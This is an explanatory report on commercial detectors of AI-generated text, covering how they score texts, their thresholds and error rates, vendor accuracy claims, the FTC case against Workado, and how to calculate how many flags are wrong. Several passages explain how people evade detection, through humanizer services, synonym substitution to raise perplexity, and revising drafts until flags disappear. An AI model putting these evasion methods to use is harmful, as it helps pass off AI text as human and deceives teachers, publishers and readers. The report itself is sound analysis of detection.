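# Commercial detectors of AI-generated content: error rates, vendor incentives and lessons for AI oversight

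## What the tools do and who buys them

Commercial detectors of AI-generated content are software products that estimate whether a person or an AI system produced a piece of work. Most appeared after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word). Teachers soon had to mark essays that their students had not written, and journal editors received manuscripts citing papers that did not exist. Vendors offered software to find both. The tools flag suspect items, but a flag does not establish misconduct, and the share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the product, its version and the material.

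### The products and their buyers

Vendors sell three kinds of tool. A text detector assesses whether AI wrote a text; Turnitin, GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai are the best-known vendors. A reference checker tests whether the works in a bibliography exist and whether the entries describe them correctly, mostly by searching databases and the web. It is mainly used to find fabricated references, which are citations to non-existent works, often invented by a language model. GPTZero sells a reference checker alongside its text detector, and Grounded AI sells one to publishers. An image-screening tool compares the figures in a research paper with each other and with published images, and looks for signs of alteration or AI generation. Proofig and Imagetwin specialise in image screening.

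Some vendors now bundle text and image detectors. In February 2026, Pangram announced that its text detector would join PubShield, Proofig's suite for scientific publishers, so that journals could screen a manuscript's text and images through one supplier (Pangram, 2026).

Schools and universities are the most visible customers. Turnitin had sold them similarity checking, which compares an essay with earlier texts to find copying, for 25 years when it added AI detection in April 2023. According to Turnitin (2023), the feature went to more than 10,700 institutions and 2.1 million educators inside products they already used, with no extra steps, so many universities acquired a detector without choosing one. Turnitin's customers also include publishers and corporations. GPTZero reports use in over 3,500 colleges and lists publishers, recruiters, copywriters and marketers among its other customers,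 while Originality.ai aims mainly at marketing and web content. Large academic conferences have much the same need as journals, since they receive far more submissions than their volunteers can read closely.

Pangram has gone further than most vendors in selling to platforms. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) lists among its partners NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, and Tremau, a content moderation company. Its best-known deal is with the newsletter platform Substack. Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026) reports that readers can scan any post or comment of more than 100 words published after July 21, 2026, and get an estimate of how much of it AI wrote. Writers can scan their own drafts, and can report and remove scans they believe are mistaken.

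That last provision is unusual. In most of these sales, the person a flag can hurt (a student, job applicant or author) neither buys nor uses the tool.

### Scoring how predictable the words are

The older way to detect AI text is to use a language model to measure how likely the text is. Language models write by picking likely next words, so text written by one should also score as likely under another.

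To exploit this, a detector splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a language model of its own. For each token the model gives the probability of that token coming next, given everything before it. The detector combines the probabilities into one number, the perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

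Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Low perplexity means the text is predictable, which the detector counts as a sign that AI wrote it.

GPTZero's first public model, in January 2023, worked this way. *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, by GPTZero's founder, Tian, gives the example of the fragment "Hi there, I am an AI". Perplexity is low if the next word is "assistant", but much higher if it is "potato", which makes a human author more likely. Tian suggests 85 as a rough dividing line, with human text above it, but adds that there is no absolute scale. The score depends on which language model calculates it.

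GPTZero combined perplexity with burstiness, which measures how much the perplexity varies over a document. A simple version is the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities. People tend to mix predictable sentences with unusual ones more than language models did, at least in early 2023.

The method's weakness is that people also write predictable text. A lab report or legal notice written by a person will use conventional phrasing and so have low perplexity. Famous texts score even lower. Pangram, which sells a competing method, points out that perplexity detectors label the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated, because it appears so often in language models' training data that every next word is easy to predict. Pangram has an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. Writers can also evade detection easily by replacing some words with less common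 synonyms, which raises the perplexity.

Closed models such as ChatGPT pose a further difficulty. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) notes that an exact perplexity calculation needs the model that generated the text, which outsiders have only if its developer has released it. Otherwise a detector must use a substitute model, which becomes outdated. In February 2026, GPTZero's own staff published a comparison, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), that included the free detector Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models. Using two Llama 2 models from 2023, Binoculars caught under 2% of peer reviews written by recent AI systems.

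GPTZero stopped using perplexity and burstiness in autumn 2023, according to its *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, updated in July 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tested the June 2026 versions of three text detectors, still wrote that GPTZero relies on both measures.

### Learning from labelled texts

The newer method uses a trained classifier, a neural network that learns to separate human from AI text from many examples labeled as one or the other. Developers don't specify which features the network should look for. During training, its weights are adjusted until its outputs match the labels, and it then applies those weights to new texts.

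Emi and Spero describe the procedure for Pangram's 2024 version. The company began with about 28 million human-written documents, all from 2021 or earlier and so unlikely to include AI text. For each human text it selected, it had a language model write one on the same topic and of about the same length. For a restaurant review, the prompt gave the business's name, the star rating and the word count. Without this matching, the human texts might be mostly reviews and the AI texts mostly essays, and the network could score well by telling reviews from essays.

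Ordinary training then ran into a limit. Accuracy stopped improving at around 40,000 examples per kind of text and would not go above 98%, apparently because most examples were too easy to teach the network anything more. Pangram's answer has four steps:

1. Run the partly trained classifier over the large pool of human texts.
2. Collect human texts that it wrongly flags.
3. Have a language model write a matching AI text for each of them.
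4. Add both to the training set, retrain, and repeat for as long as the classifier improves.

This technique, called hard negative mining, cut the share of human texts wrongly flagged from 2.29% to 0.02%, by Pangram's own measurement. In 2024 the company could not apply it to student writing because it had only 23,000 human-written examples of it, although schools were already among the detector's intended users.

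GPTZero's current detector is also a trained classifier. Adam and colleagues report that the company keeps collecting new human and AI texts, lets users dispute verdicts, and groups the disputed documents to find the kinds of writing on which the detector fails. The company also trains the detector on the output of "humanizers", services that rewrite AI text so that detectors miss it.

The network classifies each document as human, AI or mixed, where mixed means part human and part AI. The mixed class removes an ambiguity in older tools, whose users could not tell whether a score of 50% meant that AI had written half the document or that there was a 50% chance it had written all of it. GPTZero also scores each sentence.

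A classifier may learn to detect something other than authorship, and this is hard to tell from outside. Adam and colleagues describe a collection of scientific papers in which the human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts had normal formatting. A network trained on them could tell them apart by checking the spacing. GPTZero removes such quirks from its data where it finds them.

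In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text, drawn from a list that included vocabulary range, readability and repetition. The classifiers did nearly as well as the leading systems on one standard benchmark, but much worse on other kinds of text and on the output of other AI models. The features that most influenced their verdicts also differed from one benchmark to the next. These were small research classifiers, and commercial vendors train on far more varied material, so the results don't establish how accurate Turnitin or Pangram is. They do suggest that a high score on text similar to a tool's training data is weak evidence that the tool can recognise AI writing in general.

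### Turning a score into a label

A classifier's raw output is a number, or one number per class. The user usually acts on a label, and the vendor gets from one to the other by setting a threshold, the score above which the tool flags an item. Pangram publishes its cut-offs. In version 3.3, from May 2026, the score runs from 0 to 1, and Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, give the bands as follows:

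| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | Human |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Lightly AI-assisted |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Moderately AI-assisted |
| 0.75 and above | AI |

An essay at 0.74 and another at 0.76 are almost the same as far as the network is concerned, but they get different labels.

Raising a detector's threshold for labelling text as AI reduces the number of human texts it wrongly flags but lets more AI texts through. Vendors mostly favour reducing false flags. After GPTZero's network classifies a text, a further step changes low-confidence "AI" and "mixed" results to "human". Adam and colleagues justify this step by saying that false allegations do harm and that most users never set their own threshold. A "human" label from GPTZero can therefore mean either that the text looked human or that the evidence of AI was too weak to report.

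Such caution can let AI-rewritten text pass as human. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram 3.3.2 on scientific abstracts. The tool wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 abstracts in the human comparison set. Among abstracts that language models had rewritten, it labelled 26.5% as fully human in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. Rewritten abstracts are harder to detect than text that AI wrote from scratch, but researchers commonly use these models for rewriting.

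The buyer's rules also affect the threshold. GPTZero rates its confidence in each verdict as low, medium or high, and an institution must decide which levels to act on and whether a mixed verdict counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested several rules on application essays written before ChatGPT existed. When the rule both counted mixed verdicts and accepted lower confidence, the share of essays GPTZero wrongly flagged rose about tenfold. Pangram's share also rose sharply when mixed verdicts counted.

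Thresholds and scores also change with each release, sometimes quickly. Pangram issued version 3.3 on May 13, 2026, version 3.3.1 on May 15 and version 3.3.2 on May 18. Version 3.3 rescaled the score, so a cut-off that a buyer had chosen for version 3.2 no longer meant the same thing, and version 3.3.2 changed under 3% of predictions. By July the company had moved to a new model, which *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes.

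### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Such a verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, so the table below has four cells. The counts come from Epoch AI's test of Originality.ai (Turbo 3.0.2, June 2026). The human passages were written before 2022. For the AI passages, Epoch AI showed language models five pieces by a real author and asked for a new one in the same style, which makes these passages unusually hard to detect.

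| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 244 (rightly flagged) | 53 (missed) | 297 |
| Human-written | 19 (wrongly flagged) | 476 (rightly passed) | 495 |
| Total | 263 | 529 | 792 |

Five measures follow from it:

- The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that the tool wrongly flags: 19 of 495, or 3.8%.
- The false-negative rate is the share of AI-made items that it fails to flag: 53 of 297, or 17.8%.
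- The detection rate is the share of AI-made items that it does flag, which is one minus the false-negative rate: 244 of 297, or 82.2%.
- The base rate is the share of all checked items that really are AI-made: 297 of 792, or 37.5%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that the tool rightly flagged: 244 of 263, or 92.8%.

Reference checkers try to distinguish genuine references from fabricated ones. Image-screening tools try to distinguish genuine images, meaning unaltered ones, from those that are manipulated or AI-generated.

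People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In Epoch AI's test, the 19 wrongly flagged passages were 3.8% of all human passages, which is the false-positive rate, and 7.2% of all flagged passages. An instructor looking at a flagged essay needs the second figure, which depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all passages that AI wrote. Epoch AI set the base rate when it decided how many passages of each kind to include, but a school cannot set it and usually does not know it.

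### What a tool can look up and what it must infer

A reference names authors, a title, a journal and a year. A reference checker can search for the work, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the search. A failed search does not quite prove that the work does not exist, because databases have gaps, but a librarian could settle the question. Similarity checkers have the same advantage because they can show the earlier document that an essay matches, as CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, points out.

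A text detector usually cannot provide comparable evidence, because the finished text does not record how it was produced. The tool can only indicate that the style resembles one group of examples more than another. Several products highlight suspicious sentences, which shows where the resemblance lies but adds no independent evidence.

Watermarks are a partial exception. The company that runs the language model builds a hidden statistical pattern into the text as the model produces it. In one design that Emi and Spero describe, the model uses a secret set of "green" tokens more often than it would by chance, and a program with access to the set can count them. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that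 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is adding text watermarks for that reason. OpenAI will do the same for ChatGPT text in the EU, according to Southern's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026).

Watermarks do not settle whether AI wrote a text. OpenAI found in tests that editing can weaken its watermark. Anthropic does not offer its own as definitive proof that Claude wrote a text, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that some older Claude models may not add the mark reliably when a user changes certain generation settings. A missing watermark is even weaker evidence, since the text may come from a model that doesn't add one.

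### From research demonstrations to a market

Both detection methods are older than ChatGPT. GLTR, a research tool from 2019, showed readers how predictable each word of a text was. The GPT-2 Output Detector was a classifier trained to recognize text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Interest came mostly from researchers until GPTZero appeared in January 2023 and, by Tian's account, drew half a million users in its first week. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023) studied eight publicly available detectors, chosen after a search of social media, news and earlier research in January and February of that year.

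OpenAI released an early detector, a free classifier trained on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic, on January 31, 2023. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the tool detected 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones, even though OpenAI had set the threshold high to protect human writers. The company called the tool very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, recommended it only for English, and warned that it sometimes gave wrong verdicts with extremely high confidence. It also asked people not to base decisions mainly on the classifier. OpenAI withdrew it on July 20, 2023, citing its low rate of accuracy.

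The withdrawal counts against that classifier more than against detection in general, since later tools have done much better on many kinds of text. It did show that a company can build a language model without being able to build a good detector for it. The withdrawal also did little to slow demand. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* reported in the same month that Turnitin's tool had checked 65 million essays in three months. Turnitin (2024) reported a total of over 200 million papers after one year.

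The University of Kentucky's teaching centre now counts dozens of stand-alone detectors, besides those built into other software. It recommends none of them for assessing students, and the university has no licence for any. Buyers may also soon question whether they need a specialised product. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (November 2026) asked general-purpose language models how much of a document AI had written, and counted any answer of at least half as a flag. The models rarely flagged documents written entirely by people.

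## Reading a vendor's accuracy claim

A claim such as "99% accurate" merges a detector's results on human and AI texts into one number. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it depends on the mix of texts in the test as well as on the tool:

$$\text{accuracy} = b\,d + (1-b)(1-f)$$

Here $b$ is the base rate of AI text in the test, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. Suppose a detector catches every AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It is 99% accurate on a test where AI wrote 80% of the texts, but 95% accurate in a class where nobody used AI. One student in twenty in that class is falsely flagged. GPTZero advertises its results on a University of Chicago benchmark with the same 80% mix, made up of 1,992 human texts and four AI versions of each.

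Vendors don't always keep the measures apart either. Tian, Cui and Adam, in *How AI Detection Benchmarking Works at GPTZero*, explain the company's 99% accuracy as classifying AI writing correctly 99 times out of 100, which is a detection rate. They also promise a false-positive rate of no more than 1%, but their own results from November 2023 show 2%, with no AI texts missed. (With equal numbers of human and AI texts, that does come to 99% accuracy.)

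A reader can sometimes calculate an error rate that a vendor leaves out. *Year in Review 2025*, Originality.ai's summary of its releases, gives the company's multilingual model an accuracy of 97.8% and a false-negative rate of 1.99%. If half the test texts were human-written, the false-positive rate was about 2.4%.

### Turnitin's "less than 1%"

Turnitin has narrowed its best-known claim, which is about false positives. An early post, *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, gave the rate as less than 1% without qualification. Seven weeks after the launch, Turnitin (2023) reported that results in real-world use differed from those in its laboratory. It had run 800,000 papers from before ChatGPT through the detector and found more false positives where the tool attributed less than 20% of a document to AI. Since then the company has claimed a rate below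 1% "for documents with over 20% of AI writing".

That wording is confusing because a paper written entirely by a person contains no AI writing. The 20% is the tool's own estimate. According to Turnitin's current FAQ, the detector scores each sentence from 0 to 1, labels those above a threshold as AI, and reports the labelled share as the document's percentage. It skips lists, tables and references, and needs at least 300 words of prose. A human-written paper therefore counts as a false positive in the 1% figure only if the tool labels more than a fifth of its sentences as AI.

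Instructors used to see a percentage for those lower-scoring papers. In 2023 they told Turnitin that they disliked the idea of hiding the percentage, but since July 2024 the report has shown only an asterisk, according to the release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*. Instructors can still see from the asterisk that the tool found something, and the 1% figure does not cover those papers.

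Turnitin also publishes a sentence-level rate of about 4%, which measures something different. Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, calls it a false-positive rate in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, but she explains it as the chance that a highlighted sentence was written by a person. If the tool highlights 1,000 sentences, 40 of them wrongly, in a batch with 9,000 human sentences, then 4% of the highlights are wrong, but the false-positive rate is 40 out of 9,000, or 0.44%. Turnitin's label makes its tool look worse than it needs to, and Pudasaini and colleagues repeat the figure as a false-positive rate.

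The 4% is also an average over very different papers. In Turnitin's 2023 analysis, 54% of the wrongly highlighted sentences were right next to AI writing, and only 10% had none nearby. Turnitin says its new model architecture of October 2026 is more accurate at these boundaries between human and AI text. But if the tool flags an essay written entirely by a student, every highlighted sentence is wrong.

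To keep false positives low, Turnitin accepts that it will miss some AI text, and says it is "comfortable with that". Its example is a paper that it scores as 50% AI writing but that could contain as much as 65%. A school can't work out from this example how many AI-written essays go undetected, because it doesn't give a detection rate.

The test material is the strongest part of the claim. Before each update, Turnitin runs the model on more than 700,000 academic papers that predate ChatGPT, which are the right kind of text and almost certainly written by humans. But because the papers are old, they can't show how the detector treats work that students write with newer editing tools. Turnitin reports that changes made by Grammarly and other grammar checkers did not trigger a flag in most cases, though it expects the detector to flag text from Grammarly's generative features.

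### What the other vendors claim

Pangram's headline false positive rate is 1 in 10,000. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) gives separate rates by kind of text: 0.004% for academic essays, 0.05% for poems and 0.23% for recipes. The recipe rate is nearly 60 times the essay rate. Emi advises against screening bullet points, mathematics, single sentences and formulaic text such as instruction manuals, so a buyer with that sort of material shouldn't rely on the headline rate.

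Pangram has since published a lower false-positive rate of 0.0041% for Pangram 4, released in July 2026, along with a detection rate of 99.66%, both on the company's own benchmarks (The Decoder, *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents*). Its press release for the launch still gave the false-positive rate as "1 in 10,000" (Pangram, 2026). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an outside study, found that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages that the study treats as human-written, which is consistent with the older figure.

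Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a very large test. If a detector makes no mistakes on $n$ human texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A perfect result on 1,000 texts therefore only rules out rates above about 0.3%, and supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 texts with no mistakes.

Pangram's largest test sets hold up to 10 million texts, too many for anyone to read and check for suitability. Its hand-checked sets have only about 1,000 texts each, but the checking matters. According to Emi, an early Pangram model did very well on a large Wikipedia collection but badly on articles that staff had picked by hand, because it had learned a quirk in how the large collection formatted name pronunciations.

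Originality.ai sells several models with different error rates. It claimed 0.5% false positives for Lite 1.0.1, released in June 2025, and launched Lite 1.0.2, Turbo 3.0.2 and Academic 0.0.5 that September. Readers can't use a claim about Lite to judge Turbo, which wrongly flagged 3.8% of human passages in Epoch AI's test. Emi quotes a claimed rate of 0.2% for Copyleaks and objects that the data behind it isn't described.

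Vendors also test each other, and the results are less flattering:

| Detector | False-positive rate its vendor claims | False-positive rate a competitor measured |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | below 1%, for scores above 20% | 2% (GPTZero, November 2023) |
| GPTZero | at most 1% | 2.01% (Pangram, published March 2025) |
| Originality.ai | 0.5% (Lite 1.0.1, June 2025) | 4.79% (GPTZero, in a test of 3,000 samples) |
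| Copyleaks | 0.2% (as Pangram quoted it, March 2025) | 8.2% (GPTZero, August 2024, documents mixing human and AI text) |
| Pangram | about 0.01% (March 2025); 0.0041% (Pangram 4, July 2026) | 0.05% (GPTZero, published 2026, one error in 1,992 texts) |

The competitor's figure is higher in every row. Part of the gap comes from the test material and the scoring. In the Copyleaks row, GPTZero counted labeling a part-AI document as wholly human or wholly AI as an error, and acknowledged that its rivals were not good at classifying mixed samples. Originality.ai's rate varies greatly even when GPTZero is the tester. GPTZero measured 4.79% in its own comparison but only 0.11% on the Chicago texts, where it had processed about two-thirds of the predictions. A buyer learns more from a small test on the kind of documents it handles than from any number in this table.

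### Thresholds, mixed verdicts and versions

A false-positive rate applies only at the threshold the tester used. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports results for free research detectors on a public benchmark. GLTR flagged 99.3% of the human texts at a threshold of 0.5, which looks like a natural midpoint, but only 0.05% at 0.95. Binoculars flagged almost none at any threshold. A buyer who sets a custom threshold on a commercial tool has the same problem, since the vendor's published rate no longer applies.

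To compare two tools fairly, a tester can adjust both to the same false-positive rate and then compare how much AI text they catch. *SnapJudge* (2026), which tested detectors on mathematical writing, did this for Pangram 4. It reported results once with Pangram's own labels, for which the company states a false-positive rate of about 0.004%, and once with the threshold reset to give a rate of 0.1%.

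How a vendor counts mixed verdicts can change a result almost as much. The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy* gives the company's results on human-written essays. Pangram 3.0 labelled 0.0064% of them (about 1 in 15,000) "fully AI-generated", but it gave 0.16% (about 1 in 600) some kind of AI label, most often "slightly AI-assisted". At a university that bans all AI assistance, the relevant false positive rate is therefore 25 times the advertised one.

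Counting "mixed" verdicts as detections raises the false-positive rate but lowers the share of AI texts missed. In Epoch AI's June 2026 test, where AI imitated particular authors, Pangram missed 10.1% of the AI passages when "mixed" counted as a miss and 6.1% when it counted as a detection. GPTZero missed 10.8% and 8.8%, respectively. A vendor could report a correct false-positive rate that counts "mixed" as human alongside a correct detection rate that counts it as AI.

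GPTZero's results on the Chicago benchmark depend on several such choices. The company says that the university's researchers had read the wrong field in its software's output, an average over sentences instead of the verdict on the document. It therefore rescored the texts, counting "mixed" and "lightly edited by AI" as AI, and reported 0.05% false positives and a 99.3% detection rate. Counting those labels as AI can raise both rates. GPTZero also compared its model of December 18, 2025 with Pangram labels from when the dataset was collected, which may have favoured the newer product. GPTZero may well be right about the output field, but a company that rescores a test of its own product makes these choices knowing which ones help it.

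### The case against Workado

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, acted against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, over the accuracy claim for its "AI Content Detector". Workado sold the tool to marketers, students and other writers, at one stage for $49 a month. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia.

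Workado's model came from students in Norway, who had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their test on academic text. They had also published results for a mix of human and AI non-academic writing, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model detected 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado itself had not tested the model on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

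Press coverage of the case often needs to be read as carefully as an advertisement, because the FTC's own April 2025 announcement gave 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content when it was the detection rate. If that figure came from the same test as the 74.5%, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of human writing. The model was poor at detecting AI marketing copy, but it would have falsely accused human writers much less often than a coin toss would.

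The commissioners approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, which runs for 20 years, the company may make claims about how well its text or image detectors work only if they are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must also email its customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The order does not require a fine or a refund.

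For other buyers, the most useful part is the list of test records that Workado must keep. Nothing stops a university from asking any vendor for the same things:

- the test protocol, and the reasons for the method and the measures
- the test data, with its sources and the number of items in each class
- how the company prepared the test data, and whether it prepared the training data differently
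- what it did to keep training texts out of the test
- why the test texts resemble what customers will submit
- the statistical analysis, including the table of right and wrong verdicts

The order requires Workado to keep these records but not to publish them. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make the company submit its tools for independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already offered enough protection.

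### What buyers and accused people cannot see

Turnitin says it trained its detector on academic writing from many regions and subjects, including work by second-language writers, and lists more than 30 language models whose text it can detect. It does not state the threshold at which the detector labels a sentence as AI-written. The newest models listed in its FAQ date from March 2026, although the FAQ also describes an update from October. The detector may well catch text from newer models too, but a buyer should ask for figures.

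Turnitin's report goes to instructors and administrators, and an accused student sees it only if an instructor downloads and shares it. The report also doesn't contain reasons in the ordinary sense. Turnitin says its verdicts come from many learned patterns working together, so individual predictions "may not always be explainable in simple feature-by-feature terms".

Updates are even harder to follow. On August 27, 2025 Turnitin began detecting text altered by "bypassers", its name for humanizers. On October 14, 2025 and February 12, 2026 it changed the English model to "improve recall" (catch more AI text) "while maintaining a low false positive rate". The release notes for those two changes give no error rates. Customers did not need to change any settings, the report looked the same, and Turnitin did not rescore old papers. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update*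 (2025) warned staff that a draft submitted before an update and a final version submitted after it might get different scores. A student's AI score could therefore rise even if the essay had barely changed.

In *A brief update*, Anna Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin in California, describes a marked increase in Turnitin flags in autumn 2025. Other teachers had seen the same increase, and the person in charge of the college's contract contacted Turnitin. Mills met many of the flagged students and often ended up apologising to them. She wondered whether Turnitin had changed its algorithm to catch paraphrased AI text.

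That guess is plausible because the release notes show that Turnitin extended or retuned the detector twice between late August and mid-October. A detector that catches more AI text usually flags more human text too, unless the model has improved in other ways. But students may also have been using AI more. Turnitin (2026) reported that about 15% of essays since October 2025 had scored above 80% AI, up from 3% at the 2023 launch. Those two figures come from different versions of the detector, so updates could explain part of the rise. Mills's own count can't settle the matter either, because her policy is to believe a student who can discuss the essay, shows how it was written and denies using AI.

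A college could test this by keeping a few hundred student essays from before ChatGPT and resubmitting them after each update. If Turnitin's claim holds, the tool should flag about three or fewer of 300 such essays. If it flags fifteen, the college would have reason to stop acting on the tool's output until the vendor explained them.

Other vendors are more open about updates, though this doesn't always give the buyer more control. When Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026, it said the previous version had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. In its notice for version 3.3.1, Pangram said the change affected only documents over 450 words. It also kept Pangram 3 available for two months after launching Pangram 4. GPTZero updates its model every month, and its website and programming interface always use the latest version, so a customer who tested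 it in September will be using a different version by November.

### Does secrecy keep detectors working?

Vendors' main argument for withholding information is that students would use it to escape detection. Turnitin gives this reason for not naming the humanizers it can detect. The argument is reasonable, since a student with such a list would choose a humanizer that wasn't on it. But Turnitin publishes a list of the language models it can detect, which carries some of the same risk.

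Evaders benefit most from being able to check drafts, because they can keep revising until the flag disappears. Many vendors sell this ability. Workado's detector marked "robotic" sentences, suggested rewrites, and came in a "pro version" that the company said could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". Turnitin has a better case than most vendors for withholding the names of humanizers, because students cannot normally use its detector. If anyone can try a detector online, publishing the names would only save evaders some trial and error.

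The case for hiding thresholds is weaker, because a student can't use a threshold without seeing the sentence scores and doesn't need it if the verdict is visible. Pangram publishes its thresholds. Detection rates for each language model or humanizer are more sensitive, because they show where a tool is weak, but GPTZero publishes its rates by language model. Giving reasons for individual verdicts creates a conflict, because a list of the phrases that raised a score would help an innocent student answer an accusation but would also help a guilty one revise the next essay.

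Most of what a buyer needs is not sensitive in this way. It would not help anyone disguise an essay to know:

- how often the tool wrongly flags human texts of each kind
- how many texts the company tested, and where they came from
- how it counted mixed verdicts
- which version it tested, and when
- how far the false-positive rate moved with the latest update

Several vendors already publish parts of this list. Pangram gives false-positive rates for 22 kinds of text. In *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, Adam and Cui promise quarterly results and offer researchers the raw predictions. Mills wants independent testing to be mandatory for every detector and every update. An outside laboratory could do this testing under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rates without naming any humanizers.

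## Calculating how many flags will be wrong

Even if a vendor's false-positive rate is correct, an instructor can't use it alone to work out how likely a particular flag is to be wrong. For that, the instructor needs the positive predictive value, which also depends on the share of students who used AI.

### From error rates to the share of right flags

Suppose a university checks $N$ essays and AI wrote a share $b$ of them, the base rate. With a detection rate of $d$, the tool rightly flags $Nbd$ essays. People wrote the other $N(1-b)$, and with a false-positive rate of $f$ the tool wrongly flags $N(1-b)f$ of those. Dividing the right flags by all flags gives

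$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 essays and a tool that detects 85% of AI-written ones.

| AI-written essays | False-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1% | 1,700 | 80 | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 1% | 170 | 98 | 63.4% |
| 200 (2%) | 0.1% | 170 | about 10 | 94.5% |

The first two rows describe the same tool, and the number of wrong flags is similar. But when few students use AI, far fewer flags are correct, so more than a third of all flags are wrong. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% brings the predictive value almost back to that of the first row. Improving the detection rate helps much less. A tool that caught all 200 AI-written essays but still had a 1% false-positive rate would have a predictive value of 67%.

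*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a weaker detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. Only 16% of its flags are correct if AI wrote 1% of the essays, but 95% are correct if AI wrote half.

The same calculation is easier to do in one's head as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{right flags}}{\text{wrong flags}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

The last fraction measures how strong the evidence from a flag is. It is 85 for the tool in the first two rows and 850 for the tool in the third. If AI wrote about 1.2% of the essays, half of the first tool's flags are wrong.

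This calculation is still necessary when a detector reports that an essay is "98% AI-generated". As Schnell points out, converting that number into the probability that AI wrote the essay requires a base rate.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Schools often use the share of essays flagged as if it were the share that AI wrote. In May 2023, Higher Ed Dive reported that Turnitin had scored 9.6% of 38.5 million submissions above 20% AI. That share includes human papers that the tool wrongly flagged and leaves out AI papers that it missed. If $r$ is the share flagged, the base rate is

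$$b = \frac{r-f}{d-f}$$

If we assume the detector caught 85% of the AI-written text among those submissions and wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written text, AI had written about 10% of the submissions and 91% of the flags were right. If it wrongly flagged 4% of the human-written text instead, AI had written about 7% of the submissions and only 61% of the flags were right.

Calculating an upper limit on the share of flags that are wrong requires neither the base rate nor the detection rate. Wrong flags can't make up more than a share $f$ of all essays, so the share of flags that are wrong is at most $f/r$. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero under the strictest rule flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of essays in each of the three application years before ChatGPT could have played much part, then 9.0% in 2023 and 29.4% in 2025. If the false-positive rate stayed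 at or below 0.3%, at most about 3% of the 2023 flags and 1% of the 2025 flags were wrong. That assumption could be wrong, because people's own writing may have changed since 2022.

### One honest student, many essays

An honest student avoids a false flag on one essay with probability $1-f$, and on $n$ essays with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

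If errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays without AI has about a 33% chance of at least one false flag at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about a 0.4% chance at a rate of 0.01%. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (Ardito, 2023) gives a figure of 50.5% for a student who submits 70 pieces of work during a degree, at a rate of 1%.

The formula assumes that every essay has the same risk of a false flag and that one false flag doesn't make another more likely. That doesn't hold for a student whose usual style resembles the writing the detector tends to flag as AI-generated, because the style carries over from essay to essay.

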